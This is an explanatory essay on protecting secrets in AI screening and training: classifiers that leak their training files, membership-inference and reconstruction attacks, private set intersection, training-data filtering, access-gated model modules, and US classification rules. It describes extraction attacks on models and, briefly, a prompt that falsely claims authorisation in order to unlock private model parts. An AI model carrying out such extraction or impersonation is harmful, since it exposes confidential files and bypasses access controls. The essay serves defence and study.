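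Pappachan and colleagues also compare their method with a form of differential privacy that releases true records at random. They report that this alternative withholds about 91% of the harmless data at a strict setting (ε = 0.1) and 37% at a looser one (ε = 1). Their own method hides far less, but it protects only against rules that somebody has listed. It does not cover patterns that hold for only part of the data, because covering all of them would mean hiding nearly everything. A payroll database has few enough firm rules to list, but nobody could list all the ways one email in a manager's mailbox might help to explain another, and language models are good at finding such connections.

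Full deniability also assumes that two askers don't share their answers, and that an asker can't tell which entries are secret. If an asker can tell, they can learn something from what the software hides. Suppose Bobby and Danny have the same zip code. A zip code determines the state, so anyone who can see both zip codes and Danny's state can work out Bobby's. If Bobby's state is secret, the software might hide Danny's zip code. But an asker who knows why it is missing can conclude that Bobby lives in the same state as Danny, whose state is still visible. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, an extended version of the paper, considers how to relax the second assumption. The simplest precaution would be to hide everybody's zip code, whether or not anyone's state is secret, but that would lose a whole column of harmless data.

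## Secrets stored in the screener

A screener can leak secrets even if nobody sees its verdicts, because it needs some record of what is forbidden. The office firm might give its screener a list of terms, such as "Project Heron", "Leeds closure" and the names of nine people who are about to lose their jobs. This list is far shorter than the files it protects but contains their most sensitive information, so anyone who can open the screener's settings can quickly read the firm's main secrets.

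The firm could instead train a classifier on examples of secret and ordinary files. This leaves no list to steal, but the classifier's weights encode what distinguishes the two groups, which may be nearly as revealing.

### A million diplomatic cables

Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, trained classifiers on 981,083 US State Department cables from the 1970s that the government has since released. Officials had marked each one "secret", "confidential", "limited official use" or "unclassified". The classifiers used the words of the message, the subject line, the sender and recipient, and several filing codes. Seven algorithms voted on each cable, and the better ones' votes had more weight.

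| What counted as restricted | Restricted cables found | Flagged cables that were restricted |
|---|---|---|
| All three restricted markings | 90% | 89% |
| "Confidential" and "secret", leaving out "limited official use" | 92% | 93% |
| "Secret" only | 62% | 80% |

The paper describes the first result as finding 90% of classified cables with under 11% false positives. That 11% is the share of flagged cables that were unclassified. The classifier wrongly flagged 19% of all unclassified cables, and the 11% figure is lower only because 62% of the collection was restricted. In the manager's folder, where 20 of 1,000 files are secret, the same error rates would give 18 correct hits and 186 false alarms.

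The researchers also counted which kinds of cable were most often secret:

| Cables | Secret | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Cairo to a State Department channel marked "SS" | 104 | 109 | 95% |
| From the arms-limitation talks to the State Department | 671 | 723 | 93% |
| With the keyword "mutual force reductions" | 1,800 | 2,466 | 73% |
| With the keyword "missiles" | 1,069 | 2,336 | 46% |
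| With the keyword "music" | 26 | 6,439 | 0.4% |
| With the keyword "meats" | 5 | 4,213 | 0.1% |

These shares come from the filing data, not from the classifier's weights, but a classifier trained on these cables will pick up similar patterns. A foreign government that had obtained one in 1978 could have used it to work out which negotiations and embassies Washington guarded most closely. The words of the messages were the most useful feature, but the government could have sorted the cables without them. From the sender and recipient alone, the software could find 95% of the restricted cables, although a third of those it flagged were false alarms.

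Souza and colleagues showed how well such a tool works for searching by examining the unclassified cables that the software rated most likely to be classified. They found hundreds that the filing system listed as unclassified by mistake, including a report on Japanese sensitivity about US inspection of Japan's nuclear facilities. Other cables had been sent unclassified, although experts with security clearances said they would have been highly sensitive at the time. One contained a confidential informant's statements about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son. The researchers were looking for human error, but a spy who stole the office screener and the manager's mailbox could use the same method, starting with the 20 highest-scoring emails.

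Outsiders can also build a tool like this from leaked files. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, used 16,000 US cables from WikiLeaks. A simple model based on word counts was 99% accurate when the text contained secrecy markings, such as "(S)" at the start of a paragraph, and 86% accurate after the researchers removed them. The first version mostly detected the markings, so it would do little to find unmarked secrets. The second had to rely on the content, which makes it more useful to both the firm and a thief.

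### Working back to the training files

Membership inference attacks try to establish whether a particular document was in a model's training set, which can itself be a secret. If the firm trained its screener on real redundancy plans, an employee who found an unsigned draft could use the screener to check whether the draft was genuine.

The attack works because a model tends to give the correct label a higher probability on documents it was trained on. If that probability is p, the model's loss on the document is −log p, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and 0.70 gives 0.36. The attacker chooses a cutoff and guesses that documents with a lower loss were in the training set. Some documents are easy to classify even without training on them, so better attacks compare the loss with that of a similar model that was not trained on the document. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016),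 in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, instead trained a second model to distinguish the first model's outputs on training examples from its outputs on other examples, and showed that the attack could work on commercial services and on hospital discharge records.

Recent results vary widely. *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers* (Novak and Abusaqer, 2026) tests an attack on two classifiers that sort short texts by sentiment. Given one text from the training set and one from outside it, the attack would identify the training text about 56% of the time for one classifier and 58% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

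Language models that serve as filters can leak more. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studies models that flag harmful requests or users in distress. Against a distress classifier, its attack identified 19% of the flagged training conversations, 3.5 times as many as standard attacks, while wrongly identifying 5% of other conversations as training data. The attack focused on borderline conversations, since a model that is unexpectedly confident about one has probably memorized the answer. This is a problem for the firm, because borderline files are also the most useful for training a screener.

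Proving that a whole collection was in the training set is easier than proving it for one file. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) found that most long documents were hard to identify individually in the language model OLMo 2, but a few dozen were enough to show that the collection had been used. An opponent in a lawsuit may only want to know whether a law firm trained its screener on files from a certain investigation. Some published successes at identifying training data are doubtful. *Leak It* (2026) cites work in which programs that never queried the model outperformed attacks that did on eight benchmarks, because the training texts differed from the comparison texts in their dates or wording.

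Reconstruction attacks try to recover the training text itself. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (Elmahdy, Inan and Sim, 2022) planted sentences in a classifier's training data and tried to recover missing words by testing which ones made the classifier most confident. This succeeded "to some extent". *Deconstructing Classifiers* (Elmahdy and Salem, 2023) made the search faster by using the language model inside the classifier to suggest likely words. That attack had full access to the weights and was looking for one word in a short sentence, which is much less than a whole memo. Models that write text are more exposed. In the *Leak It* experiment, one such model reproduced the exact email address or phone number from 83 of 500 training documents.

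A screener that explains its verdicts gives an attacker more information. The explanation "Withheld because of the words 'Heron' and 'severance'" helps a reviewer check the decision but also shows part of what the screener treats as secret. Explanations can also leak information in less obvious ways. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that some scores showing how much each part of an input affected a decision also reveal whether the input was in the training set. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists later attacks that used explanations to reconstruct faces or infer a person's race or gender.

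Law firms have a commercial reason to take these risks. They use classifiers to find privileged documents, which they are allowed to withhold from the other side, and *An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review* (2021) proposes reusing labelled documents from existing cases so that lawyers needn't label new ones. EDRM's *Professional Responsibility Considerations in AI for eDiscovery* (2023), guidance for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, warns that someone who examined a model trained on several clients' harassment cases might see names and private vocabulary that it associates with harassing emails, and work out which companies had been under investigation and even who the victims were. They might also be able to work this out just by watching how the model sorts a large set of documents.

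This scenario is plausible but not a recorded case. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much a classifier of state secrets or privileged documents reveals about its training files. The experiments above used public or planted text, and their results depend heavily on the model, the length of the documents and the attacker's access.

### Protecting the screener

It is safest to assume that a screener is as secret as the files it was trained on. Under the lattice rules, a classifier trained on "confidential, HR" and "confidential, Sales" files gets the label "confidential, HR and Sales", and only people with that clearance may copy it or query it freely. Its verdicts get the same label, so the firm has to release them deliberately. This rules out some convenient designs, such as the software Souza and colleagues suggested to propose a marking for every new message, because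 every official could then test drafts against a model trained on other people's secrets.

Training a separate screener for each department or client limits what any one screener contains. According to EDRM, a model built from a single legal matter usually causes no confidentiality problem, though one trained on many matters may be more accurate. Separate models also make deletion easier. If a client wants the influence of its files removed from a shared model, the law firm may have to retrain the model without them, which is possible only if it has kept every other client's files.

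The firm can also give the screener fewer secrets. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested how well language models find sentences from internal government deliberations, which US agencies may withhold from the public. The study used a small model that runs on an agency's own computer, since sending unreviewed files to an outside service is often unacceptable. With its best prompt, which contained five example sentences, the model found 80% of the protected sentences. Real examples would put secrets in the prompt, where someone might extract them, but the model still found 75% with a similar prompt that had no examples. A larger commercial model did better with a plain question (81%) than with reasoning steps and examples (76%). Only about 54% to 56% of the sentences the models flagged with these prompts were protected, so someone would still have to check the results.

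Hiding the screener's scores makes membership inference harder, because the attack Hughes and colleagues describe uses the exact probabilities. The screener can return only "withhold" or "allow" and show the scores only to cleared reviewers. An attacker could still estimate a score by changing a document gradually until the verdict changes, so the firm must also limit the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues report that adding noise protects borderline examples, but filtering by content does not. Training for less time can also help. When Novak and Abusaqer cut one classifier's training from three passes through the data to two, the attack's success rate fell from 58.0% to 56.5%, and accuracy hardly changed.

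Differential privacy, which can protect statistics by adding noise to answers, can also limit how much any one file affects a trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one file, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain memo was in the training set. If ε is 0.1, nothing in the finished classifier can raise that estimate above 52.5%. If ε is 1, the limit is 73%. The usual way to enforce this limit is to cap each example's influence on the weights and add noise during training, which tends to make the model less accurate. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) proposes the same method as a defence against leaks through explanations.

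The definition protects individual files, but not facts that appear in many files. If 50 files mention Project Heron, the limit for all 50 together is e^(50ε). With ε at 0.1, the employee's estimate could rise from 50% to 99.3%. A differentially private classifier of the State Department cables could still reveal that the arms-limitation talks were secret, because hundreds of cables showed the same pattern.

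### Matching without showing the list

A screener that only looks for exact matches can hide its list much better. Suppose the legal department has a list of code names, the manager's computer has a list of terms from the manager's files, and neither side should see the other's list. They could compare hashes, which are numbers that software calculates from a text and that can't be turned directly back into it. But hashes don't protect secrets that are easy to guess. The firm has only 1,024 possible salaries, so anyone could hash them all and see which hashes match.

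Private set intersection prevents this by adding secret keys. One common version works like this:

1. Both sides apply the same public hash function to their terms. "Heron" becomes, say, 4.
2. The manager's computer raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, and sends the results to the legal department.
3. The legal department raises those to its own secret power, b, and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own hashed terms raised to the power b.
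4. The manager's computer raises the legal department's numbers to the power a.
5. It looks for numbers that appear in both sets. A shared term with hash h gives the same result both ways, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.

At each step, the computers keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number. If the prime is 23, with a = 3 and b = 7, "Heron" goes from 4 to 18 to 6 on one route and from 4 to 8 to 6 on the other. Anyone could find such small powers by trial and error, so real systems use numbers large enough to make that impractical.

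The manager's computer learns which of its own terms are on the list and how long the list is, while the legal department learns only how many terms the computer sent. Like any verdict, a match still reveals information, so a user who can add terms could guess code names until one matches.

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. They want to refuse orders for parts of dangerous viruses, but the orders may be trade secrets, and a list of newly discovered threats could help someone cause a pandemic. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, a free screening service that keeps both private:

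1. The DNA maker's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random value and sends it to a group of keyservers.
3. The keyservers apply a secret key to the disguised pieces and send them back. Each server has only a share of the key, and in one arrangement any three of five can do the job.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a keyed hash of each piece.
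5. It sends the hashes to a database that holds hashes of known hazards, made with the same key, and the database looks for identical ones.
6. The database replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated record of the check.

| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Keyservers | How much they have to process, but not the pieces or their hashes |
| Database | The length of the order, which hashed hazards it matches, and possibly whether it shares pieces with other orders |
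| DNA maker | The verdict and, for publicly known hazards, what matched |

The keyservers also limit how many pieces anyone can hash, which stops an attacker from testing every possibility. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in how the parts of the system identified one another, which could have let an attacker evade the limit. Version 1.1.0 fixed this weakness.

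Baum and colleagues found no random false alarms when they tested the screening on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders. Every hazard in the database was already public, so the test shows that the screening is practical but not that it would keep a valuable secret from a determined attacker.

### Checking a review without reading everything

Sometimes an organisation has to prove to an outsider that it withheld the right files. A company in a US lawsuit must give the other side its relevant documents, but the other side can't tell whether anything is missing without reading the rest. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) proposes a way to check while revealing as little as possible.

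For example, suppose ten emails mention a disputed project between one and ten times, and every email with more than some unknown number of mentions is relevant. The company says only the emails with eight, nine or ten mentions are relevant.

1. The company gives all ten emails to a trusted third party and says which three are relevant.
2. The third party looks for critical emails, meaning any supposedly irrelevant email that could be relevant even if every other label is correct. Here the only one is the email with seven mentions.
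3. The other side receives the three relevant emails and the critical one.
4. The other side agrees that the critical email is irrelevant. The dividing line must then lie between seven and eight, so the remaining six emails are irrelevant too.

The other side has read four emails instead of ten. If the company had hidden the email with eight mentions, that email would have been the critical one, and the other side would have called it relevant. No email would then have been confirmed as irrelevant, so the third party would have had to hand over all ten. Telling the truth is therefore the company's best strategy. Dong and colleagues prove that no correct method can reveal fewer irrelevant documents.

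The proof covers documents with many features if some weighted sum of those features perfectly separates the relevant documents from the rest. If no weighted sum does, the other side gets everything. Labelling errors like those in the State Department cables could easily make perfect separation impossible. Using more features makes a perfect separation easier to find, but it also makes more documents critical. Souza and colleagues described each message with 15,000 word counts. With that many features and only 1,000 emails, a weighted sum could probably fit almost any set of labels, so nearly every email would be critical and the other side would see nearly all of them.

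### Why meaning is harder to protect

Exact matching only requires checking whether two items are identical, which can be done by comparing their hashes, scrambled versions that reveal nothing else about the items. "Heron" and "Herons" have unrelated hashes, which hides the list but also means that one extra letter defeats the check.

A screener that judges meaning has to represent "people adjustments in Q3" as similar to "redundancies" in order to recognise it as a redundancy plan. Anyone who can measure that similarity can use it to search for secrets. Running the whole model on encrypted text would avoid this, but it takes far more computation than comparing hashes.

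SecureDNA partly avoids the problem because its designers make the difficult judgements in advance. They use software to predict variants of dangerous sequences, add them to the database and remove pieces that also occur in harmless organisms, so the system only has to find exact matches. The firm could do the same for code names and account numbers, but it couldn't list every way of hinting that the Leeds office will close. It can let any employee's computer check for the code names, but a model that recognises the hints should stay on a machine cleared for redundancy plans.

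## Screening training data with another model

A screener that can recognise the redundancy plans can also screen training data. Suppose the firm wants to train a new assistant on its old documents. The screener runs on a cleared machine, reads every document and removes those about pay or redundancies, and the firm trains the assistant on the rest. The circular argument fails here because the screener and the assistant are different systems. The screener has read the secrets, but the removed documents never affect the assistant's weights.

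A model that screens training data still has to recognise the forbidden material. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the training data of Anthropic's models. For one of them, the researchers trained a "canary" model on such text and flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The canary therefore had the knowledge that the researchers wanted to keep out of the final model.

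The model that screens the data can be much smaller than the model trained on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a small classifier to filter the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. But they relied on larger and more knowledgeable models to label the classifier's training examples, and they point out that such models become harder to find as the model being trained gets larger.

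### From word list to classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter meant to keep knowledge about biological weapons out of language models. As a safer stand-in, they used published research on related subjects, such as how viruses spread. The full version works like this:

1. A language model reads 15,231 papers on the forbidden subjects and picks out technical terms. After a second check, and after the researchers drop terms that are too common in ordinary biology, 6,178 remain.
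2. Ordinary software searches every training document for these terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the main collection.
3. A classifier reads the other documents in chunks and scores each chunk.
4. The software removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold that favours removing too much.

The whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, because most documents never reach the classifier.

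The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, first on a main collection of 410 million documents and then on a smaller one with more scientific text. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of the smaller one. Their weak filter did the same to the main collection but used the classifier on the smaller one, where it removed 4.96%. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

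| Filter | Forbidden subjects, multiple choice | Forbidden subjects, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Strong | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Weak | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |

In the middle test, the software checks which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options side by side. The filtered models did little better than guessing, so their higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect clues in the options. The researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues probably remained.

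Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Filtering cut their model's score on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. They don't report how much data they removed, so the two filters are hard to compare.

Their work also shows that a screener's test results can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about forbidden content, scored higher on the researchers' test documents than any other classifier they tried. But when they added it to their filter as a second stage, a model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, written by language models, were too unlike real ones. The office firm should therefore test its screener on real files.

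### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who can download a model can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training filtered models on 24,453 papers about the forbidden subjects twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, whereas defences added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text undid one of those defences, but it didn't give the filtered models any knowledge of the forbidden subjects.

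Other measurements are less favourable. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from a small model's training data. This model then needed 85 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered one, while a model that had learned biology and then undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to erase it, needed 13 million. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, removing whole documents was only 1.5 times as resistant to retraining as unlearning.

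These results matter more for skills than for secrets, because anyone who can train the assistant on the sales lead's salary already knows it. For the firm, slow relearning is mainly useful as evidence that no hidden trace of the files remains in the weights.

### A billion documents

In tests, O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught about 98% of the forbidden documents. A miss rate of 2% sounds small, but in a collection of a billion documents it can leave a great deal behind:

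| Forbidden documents in the collection | Left behind at a 2% miss rate | Left behind at a 0.1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 10,000 |

The filter also removes many harmless documents. If it removed 8.42% of the billion documents, as the word list did, and only 1 million were forbidden, it would remove about 83 million harmless ones.

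The 98% figure comes mostly from tests on scientific papers and on articles, lectures and exams that a language model wrote from those papers. The miss rate could be much higher for forum posts or other languages. The misses are also systematic, because every document that avoids the listed terms gets through.

Whether 20,000 missed documents matter depends on what the filter is protecting. The filtered models resisted the retraining attack, which used slightly more documents than that. But documents that a model sees throughout its training may teach it more than the same documents added at the end. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish, and found that its Spanish quickly improved when even a small share of the Spanish texts got past the filter. A single salary is even harder to protect, because one missed line could disclose it.

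### Removing words instead of documents

Forbidden material often appears inside harmless documents. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in the English pages it was trained on. Removing every page with a French phrase would also have removed a lot of English text.

Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens. Their classifier marks the forbidden ones, and the software either stops the model from learning to predict them or replaces them with a placeholder. In the office, this would remove only the paragraph about salaries from a 40-page project plan.

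The researchers tested the method on medical knowledge. Their largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models, but the researchers warn that this trend could reverse if very large models can learn from the few samples that a filter misses. Errors in the labels also weakened the filter sharply. Removing more text made up for some of this, but the model then lost more of its other knowledge.

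The filtered models could still recognise medical text. After some training in refusing medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, but it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. It probably learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease because both were unfamiliar. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a whole subject it knows little about, but it may struggle to distinguish between topics within that subject.

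*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which uses the removed documents to train the model away from the forbidden subject. Suppression can make the subject harder to learn later. But it requires the model being trained to process the forbidden text, instead of leaving that to a separate screening model, so it looks like a poor choice for salaries.

### Reading or inferring what the filter removed

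Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. One of the defences applied after training made it harder for models to use the summaries, but no defence or combination of defences withstood both retraining and access to the text. An assistant that has never trained on the salary spreadsheet can likewise quote from it once a search tool returns it.

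This can be an advantage. The researchers suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a database and let its model consult it only for trusted users. The office firm could likewise train its model on no secret data and use permission checks to control which files each user's assistant may open, since changing a permission is much easier than removing a salary from a model's weights.

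A model may also infer a fact that no training document states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies in which language models seemed to work out general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data. The paper considers it an open question whether harmless documents that pass a filter can give rise to dangerous abilities in practice.

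A model does seem to learn some of a removed subject from articles on related ones. When Shilov and colleagues removed only Wikipedia's biology articles, the model learned more biology than when they also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The experiment can't show whether the model inferred this biology from the related articles or whether those articles contained biology that the labels missed.

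O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology and, surprisingly, the models' scores on the real questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model has recovered the missing facts.

### Compartments inside a model

Filtering removes the same data for every user, although a payroll officer, for example, may want a model trained on pay data. *DOMBA* (2024) describes the basic solution as training a separate model for each level of access, but this becomes expensive as the number of levels grows. Another solution is to train separable parts of one model on the restricted data and switch those parts on only for cleared users.

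FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, present, lets organisations do this without sharing their files. In the office, it would work as follows:

1. The firm starts with a model trained on public data.
2. Each department takes a copy, freezes its weights and trains an additional part, called an expert, on the department's own files.
3. The firm joins the experts to the public model. A small component called a router chooses which experts process each token.
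4. When a salesperson uses the assistant, the software leaves out the HR expert.

Leaving out the expert removes what the model learned from the HR files, because no other part of the model trained on them. Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven collections standing in for private data, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. Adding the experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Leaving out the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected its performance on other tasks.

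The researchers also tried to extract the training text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether it could continue them almost word for word in any of ten attempts. The public model, which had never trained on the documents, did this for 0.1% of them, apparently because some text is very predictable. The mathematics expert's model did it for 1.6%, and the combined model with that expert switched on did it for 0.7%. An expert can therefore reveal some of its training data to anyone allowed to use it. Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training for sensitive files.

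### Leakage between the parts

FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on sorting the files correctly. If somebody has saved a salary list among the sales files, the sales expert will learn from it.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that can reduce the damage from missing labels. Training normally adjusts weights throughout a model, but gradient routing controls which weights each document can change. In Shilov and colleagues' version, documents labelled as forbidden change only a reserved set of weights, while unlabelled documents can change any weights in the model. Once the reserved weights have specialised in the forbidden subject, unlabelled documents on that subject mostly change those weights too. After training, the software sets the reserved weights to zero.

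The researchers measured how much still leaked into the rest of the model. They define leakage as the amount of forbidden text that would teach an ordinary model as much, divided by the amount of unlabelled forbidden text in training. In one run on English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, and after the deletion the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

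965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With plain filtering, leakage would be 1, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the largest model tested, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. That model had only 64 million weights, and the results concern a whole language rather than individual secrets.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their system, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the model. If h is the input to a layer, E₁ is the shared core and E₂ to E_N are the modules, the layer's output is:

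E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Each m is 1 if the user may use that module and 0 if not. With one module for HR and one for sales, the firm could serve all four combinations from a single model.

GRAM's results were close to those of separately filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. With the restricted modules off, GRAM predicted restricted text as well as an unfiltered model that had done 60% of its training, while filtered models did as well as one that had done 85%. Much of GRAM's remaining ability to predict this text is ordinary language skill, so the 60% doesn't mean that it kept 60% of the restricted facts.

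But GRAM's separation is looser than FlexOlmo's. In the tests on realistic data, about half of the restricted batches also changed the shared core, because this helps the model learn the subject. After a module is switched off, the model therefore still has weights trained on restricted text. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted restricted text on average, not whether anyone could extract a particular passage. GRAM's separation may be good enough for virology, but for a salary spreadsheet the firm should prefer a design whose shared weights are never trained on it.

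The switch also needs protection. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), software outside the model decides whether the private parts may run, so nobody can turn them on by claiming in a prompt to be the payroll officer. If the authorisation is missing or malformed, the parts stay off. The design also keeps each request's stored calculations separate, since those from an authorised user's request could otherwise leak into someone else's. But even if the HR part provably didn't run, the salaries may also be stored elsewhere in the model. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), keys unlock parts of a model, and a stolen key works until somebody changes it.

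*DOMBA* instead allows every part of the model to be trained on secrets. It trains two models on different restricted data and combines their predictions so that a word is likely only if both models give it a high probability. If only one model's training data includes the sales lead's salary, the combined model is unlikely to produce it. This fails if both datasets contain the same secret, so somebody has to know which departments share secrets before training starts.

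## How governments and courts screen secrets

Every design so far needs someone who is allowed to read the secrets in order to sort them. Governments and courts have long employed such people. They clear some readers and keep them apart from everyone else, so nobody has to judge a document they aren't allowed to see.

### Who decides that something is secret

The main American rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under the order, a person has access to a secret if they have the opportunity to learn it, even if they never do. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system.

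Officials call the first decision to make a piece of information secret "original classification". Only the president, the vice-president, agency heads and officials given the power in writing may make this decision. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and the official must be able to describe the damage its disclosure could do. The level depends on that damage: "Confidential" for ordinary damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt that the information needs protection must leave it unclassified. Nobody may classify information to hide a crime or prevent embarrassment.

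Everybody else who marks documents does "derivative classification", which means applying an earlier decision to a new document. They copy the markings from their sources or follow a classification guide, which states how secret each element of a subject is and for how long. A guide for a new aircraft might make its range "Secret" and its length unclassified. A responsible official must approve the guide personally and in writing. An engineer who then writes a report on the aircraft doesn't need the authority to classify, but must be identifiable as the person who chose the markings. If the report draws on several sources, it stays classified for as long as the source with the longest duration, much as combined information takes the join of its labels.

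To read a classified report, a person must be found eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore doesn't entitle an analyst who studies Iran to read about submarine engines.

These rules roughly separate the jobs of making, applying and enforcing a rule:

| Job | Under the order | In the office firm |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | Officials with written authority classify information and approve guides | The head of HR decides that pay is confidential |
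| Applying it | Trained staff mark each new document from its sources or a guide | The payroll officer or a screener labels each file |
| Enforcing it | Agencies check eligibility and need to know, and control their computers | A monitor compares labels with clearances |

The separation is rough, because an official who classifies a single report for the first time makes a rule and applies it in one step.

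The circular problem seldom arises here, since the person who marks a document has usually written it or had clearance for its sources. It does arise, for example, when a contractor without the power to classify discovers a weakness in a weapon. The contractor has to protect the finding as if it were already secret and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The office firm's screener could likewise hold back a doubtful unlabelled file and send it to a named person with a deadline, so that the file isn't withheld indefinitely through neglect.

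The order also requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to move a small secret part into a separate addendum. In the office, this would give the assistant 39 pages of the 40-page project plan.

The government runs "special access programs" for its most sensitive information, with stricter rules than an ordinary clearance. These programs still need inspection, but an agency can limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to the office's director and one other employee, or in extreme cases to the director alone. In those cases, the chain of overseers that Trask and colleagues worried about ends, at least for that office, with the director.

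### Secrets made of harmless parts

The assistant that subtracts two salaries from a team's total produces a secret from information it is allowed to have. The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. This relationship must meet the ordinary standards for secrecy, and the individual items must not already reveal it. For example, an air base might safely publish its road closures, canteen hours and noise warnings in three separate places, but a table combining them could show when the base flies a secret aircraft.

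The rule works only if somebody notices the combination. The manager's 1,000 files contain 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and a reviewer who takes the files one at a time never considers them. A guide can list the combinations that officials already know about. An AI could search for others, and it could compare far more documents than a person can. But it would have to see all of those documents, so it would need clearance for whatever they reveal together.

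The order probably can't give an exact test, because officials who classify a compilation have to guess what a foreign intelligence service already knows. Full deniability, the standard that Pappachan and colleagues proposed for databases, instead works from a list of known rules about the data.

### Clearing the computer

A computer that processes secrets also needs approval. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) applies the order to AI and bars agency staff from entering classified information into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to an environment not accredited for secrets.

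Accreditation resembles a clearance, but it mostly concerns where information can go. The background check for a clearance tries to predict whether a person will betray a trust. An accredited network can keep a model's output inside the agency, but the model may still show a Secret report to an employee who isn't authorized to see it. The agency therefore also needs permission checks within the network.

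The notice also advises agencies to find out what kind of AI system they have. It distinguishes systems that keep adapting to new information from those whose behaviour stays fixed until a developer changes them. "Asymmetric" systems fall between these, because they take in outside information but don't pass on what their users enter. This matters for secrets because a system that learns from one analyst's question could reveal something about it to the next analyst.

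Fortune (2026) describes a design that keeps secrets out of a commercial model's weights. The files stay in a secure library, and the model receives passages only when it needs them. This works like a search that respects permissions, so it depends on the same labels.

### The State Department's cables

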